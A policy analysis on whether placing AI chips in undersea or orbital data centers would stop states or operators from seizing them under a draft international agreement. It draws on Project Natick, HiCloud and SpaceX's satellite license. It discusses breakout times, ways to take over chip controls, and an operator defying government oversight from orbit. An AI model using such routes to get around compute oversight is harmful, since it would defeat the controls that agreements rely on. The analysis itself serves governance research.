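# Orbital and undersea data centers as protection against the seizure of AI chips

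## What does it mean to seize AI chips, and why put them out of reach?

An undersea data center is a sealed vessel of servers that sits on or near the seabed and connects to the shore by cable. An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and draw power from their own solar panels. Microsoft tested servers on the seabed in Project Natick, and SpaceX, Google and others have announced plans for AI satellites. Some proposals for international AI agreements would gather AI chips into a small number of monitored sites, and a state that hosts one of them might someday take it over. Chips on the seabed or in orbit look harder to take because nobody can drive up to them, but whether they are depends on which of several different acts "take" refers to.

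### Why an agreement would gather the chips

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Developers use them for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and then for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. Training a leading model takes thousands of such chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chips are expensive, that each H100 draws 700 watts, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced ones. Governments can therefore find and count the chips far more easily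 than they can police software.

That paper, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI, if built with anything like present methods, to cause human extinction. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and monitor runs above 10^22. The limit for the ban is slightly below the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

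Inspectors cannot check what chips are doing unless they know where the chips are. Article V therefore gives each state 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into facilities that the state has declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so few households would exceed this threshold by accident.

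Chips gathered in this way are called consolidated compute, and their owners keep them. Large data centers could stay where they are and accept inspectors, cameras and other monitoring. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to monitor chips from a distance, but they judge that current chips have too many security holes and that good on-chip mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop. If inspectors could not cover all the declared sites, the technical body could demand fewer sites.

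Gathering the chips helps inspectors and anyone who might need to switch the chips off. It also leaves the host state, the state whose territory or legal authority covers the facility, with a large stock of working hardware that its police and army could reach and that it had promised not to use freely. Most AI chips already sit in relatively few large data centers, so the agreement would change their concentration less than it would change the value of cheating. While every developer is expanding, a state that seizes one data center adds only a little to an already large stock of chips, but once everyone else has accepted a cap, the same data center could put that state ahead.

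Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger. They consider an alternative, which is to destroy the chips and the factories that make them, so that a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

### Four acts and three possible seizers

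Seizure is any act by which a state or other actor gains use of chips in violation of the agreed arrangement. In the most ordinary case, a government does this without soldiers, by serving a legal order on the company that owns or runs the site. The company complies, and the same engineers keep operating the same machines for a different purpose.

Most people picture seizure as physical capture, in which police enter a building or a salvage crew hauls a vessel off the seabed. The captor then has to supply the chips with power and cooling and get past any locks the owner built into them. In a takeover of the controls, the chips stay where they are, and the attacker gains the ability to command them by hacking the network, coercing an employee or occupying the control room.

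Destroying or disabling chips is different from seizing them, although news reports and strategy papers often conflate the two. A missile, a cut cable or a remote shut-off command denies everyone the use of the chips, so the attacker gains no computing power. Article XII of the MIRI draft lists the seizure of chip clusters separately from military action to disable or destroy hardware. Under the draft, the coalition may use either against a violator, so the same physical act can breach the agreement or enforce it, depending on who does it and why.

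*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, concludes that orbital data centers would be substantially harder to steal data from but easier to destroy. Neither finding settles whether someone could seize the chips. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, leaves the hardware with its owner, and a state that shoots down a satellite destroys the chips rather than acquiring them.

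The host state has the most ways to seize the chips. It can pass a law, withdraw a license, arrest an executive or send in troops, all without crossing a border. Another state would normally have to use force, espionage or hacking, and the host might treat any of these as an attack. The operator, the company that runs the site, already controls the chips and would only have to stop following instructions.

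In *Escape Velocity*, an essay on how orbital computing would affect AI policy, Leicht takes seriously the possibility that the operator itself could defect. He imagines an AI company that believes it is close to superintelligence and stops responding to the government. American law would still apply to the company and its satellites, but officials could no longer send the National Guard into the building or switch off the local substation. They could try to shoot the satellites down, or hope that the company would still obey court orders. The distance that protects chips from a host state's soldiers would also keep soldiers away when they were trying to enforce the law.

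Of all these routes to using the chips, only physical capture requires anyone to reach the hardware.

### Breakout and the clock

A breakout is a state's sudden use of chips for AI work that an agreement forbids, before others can respond. Scher and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. In either sense the seizer is after computing time, and simple division shows how much of it a forbidden training run needs:

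time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second that each chip actually delivers)

Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit, at half its theoretical peak speed, so it performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. The first two columns of times below are based on their figures. The last column applies the same calculation to a training run a hundred times larger than the ban allows.

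| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |

A very large site could pass the legal limit in an afternoon. The draft's dispute procedure takes longer. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the coalition's council calling for one. Inspectors already on site should raise the alarm much sooner, and the draft lets states skip the usual preliminary steps in an emergency. Scher and colleagues also set the limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous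 with 2025 methods, so passing it would not yet be a catastrophe. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly two weeks even on 100,000 H100s, a long time to hold a facility while the whole coalition is watching.

The useful measure of a site's safety is therefore how long whoever seizes it could run the chips before others stop them. If a government overruns a data center in an hour and the coalition disables it the next morning, the government gains at most a day of computing. It could gain years of computing from a site that takes months to capture if nobody can switch the site off afterward.

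Delay offers less protection against inference than against training, because a seizer who already has a capable model can run it on the captured chips at once. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgment becomes less reliable as models improve, and the researchers warn that monitoring inference would become harder too.

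### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

A state may decide against seizing the chips because it expects the attempt to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. A bank vault deters a burglar this way if he knows he cannot open it. Under deterrence by punishment, a burglar who could open the vault leaves it alone because he fears prison.

"Denial" has a wider sense in this phrase than in the discussion of destruction above. It means preventing the attacker from succeeding, whether by destroying the chips or through locks, guards and distance. Scher and colleagues rely more on destruction than on locks. They argue that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that a state which expects others to disable its chips has less reason to cheat. On this view, the chips do not have to be hard to seize as long as they are easy to break afterwards.

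Punishments in the MIRI draft start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and under Article XII they go as far as military action. The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, has pointed out that an attack on an orbital data center could lead to wider escalation if states saw it as part of a campaign against their space infrastructure. Fear of escalation might deter someone from seizing the chips, but it might equally deter coalition members from destroying chips that someone else had already seized.

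### A site nobody can walk into

The intuition behind putting data centers at sea or in space is that nobody can seize chips at a site they cannot enter. This is deterrence by denial, and it treats physical capture as the main danger. Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, states the idea most directly in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, an opinion piece that cites no sources: "A terrestrial court cannot seize an orbital server." He means this as a complaint, since he fears that companies will put their systems beyond audits and subpoenas. But he also accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over a SpaceX satellite, which weakens his claim, because a judge can give orders to the company in Texas without sending anyone into orbit.

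The companies building these sites cite power, cooling and permits as their reasons, rather than protection from seizure. Forethought says the main attraction of orbit is energy, because a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces roughly three to five times as much as the same panel at a good site on the ground. In many parts of the United States, developers on the ground can wait up to five years for a grid connection, and they need separate approvals for each new site, while satellite operators deal mainly with a few federal agencies. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, also reports that technology leaders are pitching orbit as an answer to grid constraints and community backlash. The Space Review, an online magazine, also cites the water that data centers on land use for cooling.

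Analysts do list security among the advantages. Forethought mentions protection against data theft, and the University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) includes physically separate computing among the benefits. Neither is a plan to keep chips from a host state. Leicht suspects that companies may welcome orbit because it frees them from local and national governments that can now threaten their power supply. An agreement could hardly count that as protection, since it has to guard against the operator too.

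A limited search found no authors who recommend putting AI chips in orbit to prevent their seizure. The search did not cover siting at sea. Sharma comes closest, calling on the United Nations to designate certain orbits as "International Data Commons" that no single nation or corporation could control. That protection would come from the legal regime rather than the altitude.

Scher and colleagues discuss moving chips to make cheating harder, but in a way that would make the chips easier to seize. They raise the option of placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, so that others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement, although their own draft does not include this. They also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Similarly, Leicht would not allow chips in orbit without remote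 oversight and a government-controlled kill switch. All of these measures require someone other than the owner to be able to reach the chips, physically or remotely.

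## What have undersea data centers shown?

Companies have run servers on the seabed since 2015. Microsoft sank two experimental vessels in Project Natick and then stopped building them. A Chinese company, HiCloud, now sells computing from vessels off Hainan and Shanghai. These projects showed that sealed servers can keep working under water for two years without hands-on maintenance. They show less about how to keep chips away from a host state, because all of the vessels stayed close to land.

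### Microsoft's two vessels

Sean James, who worked on Microsoft's data centers and had spent three years on US Navy submarines, helped write an internal paper in 2013 that proposed putting servers in the sea. Seawater would cool the servers cheaply, and data would travel only a short distance to many users, because about half the world's population lives within 120 miles of the sea. According to Microsoft, accommodating people was a big design problem because they take up space and need oxygen and light. The team therefore designed a vessel that nobody would enter.

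The first prototype measured 10 feet by 7 feet and weighed 38,000 pounds (17 tonnes). In August 2015 the team placed it on the seabed about a kilometer from the Californian shore, off San Luis Obispo. Fortune (2016) reported that the water was only 30 feet (9 m) deep. The prototype ran for 105 days and had about as much computing power as 300 desktop PCs. It was close enough to land to use the existing electrical grid. Staff monitored it from their offices in Redmond, Washington, and a diver checked it once a month. Cooling and other overheads added only 7 percent to the electricity the servers used.

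The second vessel, Northern Isles, was a steel tube 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across, about the size of a 40-foot shipping container. Naval Group, a French submarine builder, designed and made it. According to Microsoft, it held 12 racks with 864 standard servers and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage, in dry nitrogen at normal pressure. Pipes carried seawater through radiators on the back of each rack and out again, a method Naval Group adapted from submarines. The whole vessel drew 240 kilowatts. At 700 watts per chip, that would power at most about 340 H100s, and fewer after allowing for the power used by the rest of each server.

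Workers assembled the vessel in France, bolted it shut and drove it to the Orkney Islands in Scotland. On 1 June 2018 a crew took it out, slung between the two hulls of a barge, to the European Marine Energy Centre, a test site for tidal and wave power. A remotely operated vehicle fetched the end of a cable from the seabed. The crew attached the cable at the surface, and its power lines and optical fibers connected the vessel to the Orkney grid and the data network. They then switched the servers on and used ten winches and a crane to lower the vessel 117 feet (36 m) to the rock below. Microsoft says operational control passed to a station on shore once the vessel was down.

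The crew raised the vessel on 9 July 2020. Lowering and lifting it each took a full day and required unusually calm seas, according to Microsoft's account. The team washed off the algae and barnacles, drew air samples through a valve, and trucked the vessel to a yard on the Scottish mainland, where Naval Group unbolted one end and slid out the racks.

### How much more reliable were the servers?

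Microsoft announced that servers in the vessel had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, a report by the data center trade publication DCD, gives the counts. Over 25 months and eight days, 6 of 855 submerged servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 servers in an ordinary Microsoft data center.

- Under water: 6 ÷ 855 = 0.70 percent
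- On land: 8 ÷ 135 = 5.93 percent
- Ratio: 5.93 ÷ 0.70 = 8.4

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. If the 14 failures had fallen at random among all 990 servers, the smaller group, on land, would have had eight or more about once in 7,000 tries. The size of the advantage is much less certain. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to about 24, and four fewer failures on land would have cut the ratio from 8.4 to 4.2.

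Even that interval may be too narrow, because it assumes that each server failed independently. Microsoft kept the land servers in only a couple of racks, so a single hot spot or faulty power supply could have caused several of the eight failures. The trial is good evidence that this sealed batch failed less often than the batch on land, but weak evidence of how much less often.

Reports also disagree about how many servers were in the vessel. Microsoft gives 864, while DCD and most news reports of the comparison give 855. No public explanation has turned up. Microsoft may have left nine servers out of the comparison, perhaps because they did other work or were faulty from the start, but that is a guess. The discrepancy cannot overturn the result, because even if all nine missing servers had failed at sea, the count would be 15 of 864, or 1.7 percent, and the land servers would still have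 failed 3.4 times as often. An early report, TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*, gave eight underwater failures instead of six, which would mean the land servers failed 6.3 times as often.

Microsoft's researchers suspected two main causes. Nitrogen corrodes components less than oxygen does, and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. DCD also cites the sea's steady temperature. The trial could not separate these causes because the submerged servers had all three advantages and the land servers had none. If heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea* is right that both groups used the same hardware, the trial did rule out hardware differences as a cause.

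To find the cause, the team sent failed servers, cables and air samples to Redmond for analysis. Communications of the ACM later stated that components worked better in dry nitrogen than in air, but gave no data from a separate test. Techzine's *Microsoft halts undersea data centers* reported that Microsoft had released no further results beyond some lessons about vibration. In *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* (2026), Nir Kshetri, who studies the social effects of new technologies, still described the causes as hypotheses.

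If nitrogen and the absence of people explain the servers' reliability, an operator could get the same benefit from a sealed, nitrogen-filled room on land, and reliability would not be a reason to put chips underwater. Microsoft's own researchers raised the possibility of applying the findings to data centers on land.

### Why Microsoft stopped

In 2024 Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, told DCD that she was not building subsea data centers anywhere. "My team worked on it, and it worked," she said, adding that the company would apply the lessons elsewhere. In a separate statement, Microsoft described Natick as a continuing research platform for ideas such as cooling servers in liquid. The company did not give a reason for stopping in either statement.

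There is little public evidence on whether cost was the reason Microsoft ended the project. In 2020 Ben Cutler, who led it, said that in his economic model the vessel did considerably better than a data center on land, because so few servers failed. Microsoft published no costs with that claim. Kshetri reports that outside analysts have suggested two other reasons, environmental permits and the wish to replace computer equipment faster than a sealed vessel allows.

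Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, said in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that the sea is attractive for cooling but unattractive for everything else an operator has to do. Companies cannot easily update or upgrade hardware under water. Technicians already complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid on land, he said, so servers on the seabed would be even harder to service.

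Natick avoided the problem by doing no repairs. The operators took a failed server offline and left it in place, and planned to replace all the servers together about every five years. This works well for ordinary cloud computing, which consists of many separate jobs. If 6 of 855 servers fail, the other 849 keep running.

Hardware failures are more disruptive in AI training because thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or network cable can interrupt all of them. On land, a technician swaps the part. To replace a part in Northern Isles, the operator would have had to hire the barge, wait for calm water, spend a day lifting the vessel, unbolt it, and then seal and lower it again. The operator could instead put spare chips in every vessel, but would need many more of them if AI chips fail more often than Natick's servers did. A five-year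 cycle would also leave the owner with old chips while competitors on land installed newer ones.

DCD asked Walsh whether Natick had taught Microsoft to run data centers with robots and no people. She replied that Microsoft was looking at robots mainly because some of the new servers would be very heavy, and that it still needed people.

### China's commercial sites

HiCloud belongs to Highlander, a Chinese maritime technology company. Its first commercial site is off Lingshui, a county on the southern island of Hainan. Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) dates the site's start to December 2022, but China Daily's *Underwater data center in good condition* reports that Highlander lowered the first module on 31 March 2023 and that the site soon had two modules serving two clients.

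The Hainan modules are much heavier than Microsoft's vessel. Each weighs 1,300 tonnes, rests 35 meters down and has 24 racks for up to 500 servers, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Activates World’s First Commercial Underwater Data Centre in Hainan*. Early in 2025 HiCloud added a module for AI work. DCD's *China's underwater data center expanded* describes it as 18 meters long with 400 high-performance servers, and says HiCloud did not disclose which chips they contain. Around ten companies had signed up to use the site by then, according to Developing Telecoms' *Highlander adds new module to Hainan underwater data centre*.

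Su Yang, HiCloud's general manager, told Xinhua in June 2025 that the site's AI cluster could perform more than 675 quadrillion operations a second. Xinhua did not report the precision of the arithmetic, which is needed to interpret the figure. If Su meant 16-bit precision, the cluster is equivalent to about 680 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, it would take about 17 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The Hainan cluster is therefore small by AI developers' standards but far above the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, so its chips would fall under the agreement.

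HiCloud's plans for Hainan are much larger than what it has built. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) describes a plan for 100 modules in three phases, backed by the provincial body that manages state-owned assets. The most recent count of modules under water is three, from Soha's *Phát hiện trung tâm dữ liệu 240 triệu USD dưới đáy biển*, a Vietnamese article that draws on reporting by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet. ITPro's 2024 report that 100 units were already under water appears to confuse the plan with what had been built. HiCloud intends to add 30 modules next and 70 after that. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, and Alibaba Cloud have taken part in the project.

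Even the finished site would be small. The local power company told China Daily that it had provided 24,000 kilovolt-amperes for all three phases, which is at most 24 megawatts. Across 100 modules, that is about 240 kilowatts each, roughly what Northern Isles drew.

HiCloud's Su claimed zero server failures and no need for on-site maintenance, and an employee told Dialogue Earth that Hainan was still running without faults after 40 months. This would be a better record than Microsoft's, since a module with 400 servers would lose about three of them in two years at Natick's failure rate. HiCloud has published no failure counts, and it had not answered Dialogue Earth's request for operating data when the outlet published. *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists maintenance among the remaining engineering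 problems because a repair may mean lifting an entire module.

The second site is off Lingang, a free-trade area on Shanghai's coast. HiCloud signed an agreement with the area's administration and a local investment company in June 2025, with a planned investment of 1.6 billion yuan (about $223 million). Construction finished that October and trial operation began in February 2026, according to Seetao, a Chinese industry news site. The data center, about 10 kilometers offshore, entered full operation in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026).

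The servers are only about 10 meters below the surface, according to eWeek's *China Launches World's First Underwater Data Center to Power AI Growth*, which cites the South China Morning Post. They are also easy to find. Soha describes a bright yellow platform that stands above the water among the turbines of an offshore wind farm. The wind farm powers the servers directly through subsea cables that also contain optical fibers. HiCloud says the wind farm provides more than 95 percent of their power.

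It is unclear how much of the site is running. Most reports give its capacity as 24 megawatts, and Fierce Network's *China’s HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center* treats all of that capacity as running. But in 2025 Xinhua described two phases, a 2.3-megawatt demonstration facility and a later expansion to 24 megawatts. When the site opened, China Daily still called it a demonstration project and gave 24 megawatts as its planned capacity.

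The cooling figures also fit the smaller number. Soha cites a project assessment in which the system discharges 150 liters of seawater a second, about 5°C warmer than it came in. That much water carries away about 3 megawatts of heat, which is enough for the 2.3-megawatt first phase but far too little for 24 megawatts. The site that opened in May 2026 was therefore probably the smaller one, which could power at most about 3,300 H100s, compared with at most about 34,000 for 24 megawatts.

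Lingang's customers, like Hainan's, are close to the state. Wynne's *China announces offshore wind-powered underwater data center* quotes a Tom's Hardware report that Lingang has nearly 2,000 servers, including clusters of AI chips from China Telecom and LinkWise. The same report describes the site as a direct partnership between HiCloud and the Chinese government. The host state is therefore already part of the project, even if the water keeps others out.

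HiCloud has said it will build a 500-megawatt undersea data center, about twenty times Lingang's planned capacity. The announcements covered here do not give its planned depth or distance from land.

No other company is clearly running a commercial data center on the seabed. Techzine mentioned in 2024 that an American firm, Subsea Cloud, would build one off the coast of Washington state, but later coverage does not indicate that it is operating. Several other projects float. Kshetri describes a test near Yokohama, Japan, due to run until March 2027, with servers in shipping containers on a solar-powered platform. In Singapore, the infrastructure company Keppel has begun a four-story floating data center that it plans to open in 2028. Floating data centers also use seawater for cooling, but people can board them as they would a ship.

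### Shallow water, a nearby coast and a cable

How hard it is to seize chips from an undersea data center depends mainly on the site's depth, its distance from shore and its connections to the rest of the world.

| Site | In the water | Depth | Distance from shore | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natick prototype, California | 2015 | 9 m | About 1 km | Power from the grid on land |
| Northern Isles, Orkney | 2018–2020 | 36 m | Within 12 nautical miles by design | One cable for power and data, linked to the Orkney grid |
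| Hainan | Since 2023 | 30–35 m | No figure published, but in a bay with a station on shore | Cables to the shore station, power from the provincial grid |
| Lingang, Shanghai | Since 2025 | About 10 m | About 10 km | Cables for power and data, power mainly from the wind farm |

All four sites are in shallow water. Lingang's servers are at about the same depth as the Californian prototype, which a diver visited every month. Hainan is the only site in the table without a figure or limit for its distance from shore, but it is in a bay and has a shore station, so it is almost certainly close. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft May Deploy More Undersea Data Centers* describes Microsoft's long-term vision of unmanned modules 600 feet (183 m) down and several miles out, powered by wind or ocean currents. Microsoft never built these modules, which would still have needed a network connection.

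Companies have good reasons to keep undersea data centers close to shore. They want to be near coastal customers, and longer cables and deeper water would make installation and repair harder. If the parties to an agreement wanted chips in the deep ocean, they would have to pay for a kind of site that the industry has not built and has shown little interest in building.

The cable is the more serious weakness. In W.Media's *Beneath the waves*, James Rix of the property company JLL says disaster recovery is a problem because an operator cannot run an emergency generator under water. Anyone who controls the power supply can shut the chips down, and anyone who controls the data link may be able to use them without lifting the vessel. At Hainan, the equipment for power distribution, networking and monitoring is all inside the shore station, which the host state's police can enter.

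## Which orbital data centers are planned, and what has flown?

HiCloud already sells computing from the seabed, but companies have planned far more computing in orbit than they have launched. By December 2026, a few companies had launched small satellites with AI chips, and the best documented of these carried one to four data-center chips each. SpaceX held a license for up to one million satellites but had not launched any of them.

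### What has flown

In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for AI. Before the launch, IEEE Spectrum reported that the 60-kilogram satellite would fly on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket and work for three years. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, told the magazine that the H100 was about 100 times as powerful as any GPU computer previously in orbit. Starcloud has since used the chip to train a small AI model, according to Scripps News.

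At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, Starcloud-1's single H100 would need 32 years to reach the compute threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. If it ran without a break for the whole mission, it would get only about a tenth of the way.

China has more satellites in orbit. Forethought reports that the Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run one of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. This was inference rather than training. Qwen3 models vary widely in size, and Forethought does not say which one ran or on what chips, so the result is little evidence of how much computing the constellation can do.

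Google's first test satellite, nicknamed MVP, launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026 as one of 130 payloads on a Falcon 9. It is the size of a refrigerator, according to Scripps News, and carries four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, which together reportedly have about the computing power of one server. Google built the satellite to answer simple queries with its Gemini model for about a year. It could stay in orbit for up to six years before burning up in the atmosphere.

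Travis Beals, who leads the project, told the New York Times that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they shut down to cool off. How much work the satellite can do in a day depends on how long the cooling takes, which Scripps News does not report. Its article dates from the launch, so it describes what Google intended the satellite to compute and gives no results.

Other satellites carry much smaller processors. Kepler Communications, which runs a network of satellites that exchange data by laser, has 40 Nvidia Jetson Orin modules on 10 satellites, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA's Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit*. Jetson modules are compact, low-power computers also used in robots. Kepler offers them for jobs such as analyzing satellite images and radio signals.

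Satellites collect more images than their radio links can send to Earth, so it can be worthwhile to process the images on board and send down only the results. Rick Ward, the founder of the startup OrbitsEdge, explains the demand for computers on satellites this way in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026). One OrbitsEdge design weighs less than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and draws 10 watts, one-seventieth as much as an H100. Ward expects defense agencies to be early customers and says builders cannot start with gigawatt data centers.

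A government planning a breakout would gain almost nothing from the American test satellites. Starcloud-1 carries one H100, far below the MIRI draft's threshold of 16, and Google's satellite would exceed that threshold only if each of its TPUs had more than four times the computing power of an H100. Forethought gives too little information to compare the Chinese constellation with the threshold.

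### A single station, a tight cluster or a spread-out constellation

Engineers have proposed three ways to build larger orbital data centers. One is a single large station, which would reduce the need for fast links between spacecraft because all the chips would be in one structure. But Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that the proposed stations are much larger than any existing or planned rocket. People or robots would have to assemble a station in space, its structure would add mass, and avoiding collisions would be harder.

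Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google propose a tight cluster of smaller satellites instead. This is the design behind Project Suncatcher, the research effort that launched the test satellite. Their example has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, at an average altitude of 650 kilometers. Neighboring satellites would stay roughly 100 to 200 meters apart.

The satellites need to be this close because their chips would exchange large amounts of data by laser. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so when the distance doubles, the receiver catches only a quarter as much light. At short range, there is enough light for the fast optical equipment used in data centers on the ground. The beams are also narrow enough for two satellites to run several side by side. The researchers calculate that a pair of satellites with telescopes 10 centimeters across could run four beams at 1.25 kilometers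 and 16 at 320 meters.

Flying in formation takes less fuel than one might expect, because the satellites follow slightly different orbits that all take the same time to complete. Seen from the middle of the cluster, the other satellites drift around in a loop twice as long as it is high and return to their starting positions after each orbit. If Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed the satellites, they could do this without firing their engines.

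Earth's equatorial bulge slowly pulls the cluster out of shape. The researchers found that slightly adjusting the cluster's proportions would reduce this drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which small thrusters could correct. Thin air, sunlight and the Moon's gravity would require further corrections.

Earth's equatorial bulge also makes the plane of a suitable orbit turn once a year, so the orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun. Google would use this effect to keep its satellite cluster in a dawn-dusk orbit, a low orbit that follows the line between day and night and stays in nearly constant sunlight.

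If the satellites keep the same spacing, the number that fit in a cluster rises with the square of its radius, so a cluster with a 2-kilometer radius would hold about 324. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the number of TPUs per satellite to later engineering and cost studies, so the design's total computing power is not yet set.

SpaceX has chosen a spread-out constellation. Each satellite would carry its own computer and connect by laser to other satellites and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet network, which would relay data to the ground. If one million satellites filled the licensed altitudes evenly, each would have a cube of space about 70 kilometers on a side to itself. The satellites would actually cluster in certain orbits, but typical gaps would still be far wider than the 100 to 200 meters in Google's design. This layout suits jobs that fit inside one satellite, such as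 answering a user's question, better than jobs that must be split across thousands of chips.

The design affects how many objects an attacker would have to seize and how far apart they would be. A large station would hold all its chips in one object. Google's example would divide them among 81 satellites within 2 kilometers of one another, and SpaceX's plan would scatter them around the whole planet.

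### SpaceX's license for a million satellites

Space Exploration Holdings, a SpaceX company, applied on 30 January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company asked to operate up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, in layers up to 50 kilometers thick. That is about 59 times the 16,910 satellites that the European Space Agency counted in orbit at the time, as Saxena notes.

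FCC rules normally require the operator of such a system to deploy its satellites on a schedule and post a bond. SpaceX asked for exemptions from both. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse the license. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it needed the system to meet surging demand for AI computing.

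The FCC's Space Bureau rejected the petitions and granted the license on 25 November 2026 in order DA 26-1273. SpaceX now calls the system Starmind. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, reports that the order covers six orbital shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometers in altitude, a much narrower range than SpaceX had requested. Canales discloses that he used to work for Viasat.

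SpaceX still has to meet some deadlines. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) gives the dates set in the FCC's order, which readers can use to calculate how fast SpaceX would have to add satellites to just meet each deadline.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
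| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

SpaceX can keep the license for seven years without launching anything. According to IBTimes UK, missing the milestones would invalidate the authorization. SpaceX posted no bond, so it would lose no deposit if it missed them. The license lasts 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working properly. For comparison, the Starlink network had just over 11,000 satellites when the FCC issued the order.

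The approval is also incomplete. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 kilometers. To go higher, SpaceX must apply to modify the license and submit a final debris plan. Canales says SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of the satellites above that altitude, so most of the million still need another FCC decision. The agency also postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

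A license does not show that the plan would work either. The FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers are commercially viable, according to Canales. Starmind depends on Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, which had reached orbit only twice by the beginning of December. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article on the investor site Live Trading News, uses figures from SpaceX's prospectus to estimate that the full constellation would need about 17,500 flights, which would take about 120 years at 145 flights a year. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet.

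Sources give different dates for the first launch. RTTNews' *SpaceX Gets FCC Approval For 1 Mln Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr said it could happen in 2027. According to Live Trading News, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell told investors in October that launches would begin in 2027, but the company's prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest year for deployment.

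Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 meters, about the length of a Boeing 747, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Live Trading News, citing trade publications, reports that each would have an average of 175 kilowatts for computing and up to 250 kilowatts at peak. That average is nearly three-quarters of what Microsoft's whole Northern Isles vessel drew. A million such satellites would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average consumption of all the world's data centers in 2025.

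### Nvidia's computer for orbit

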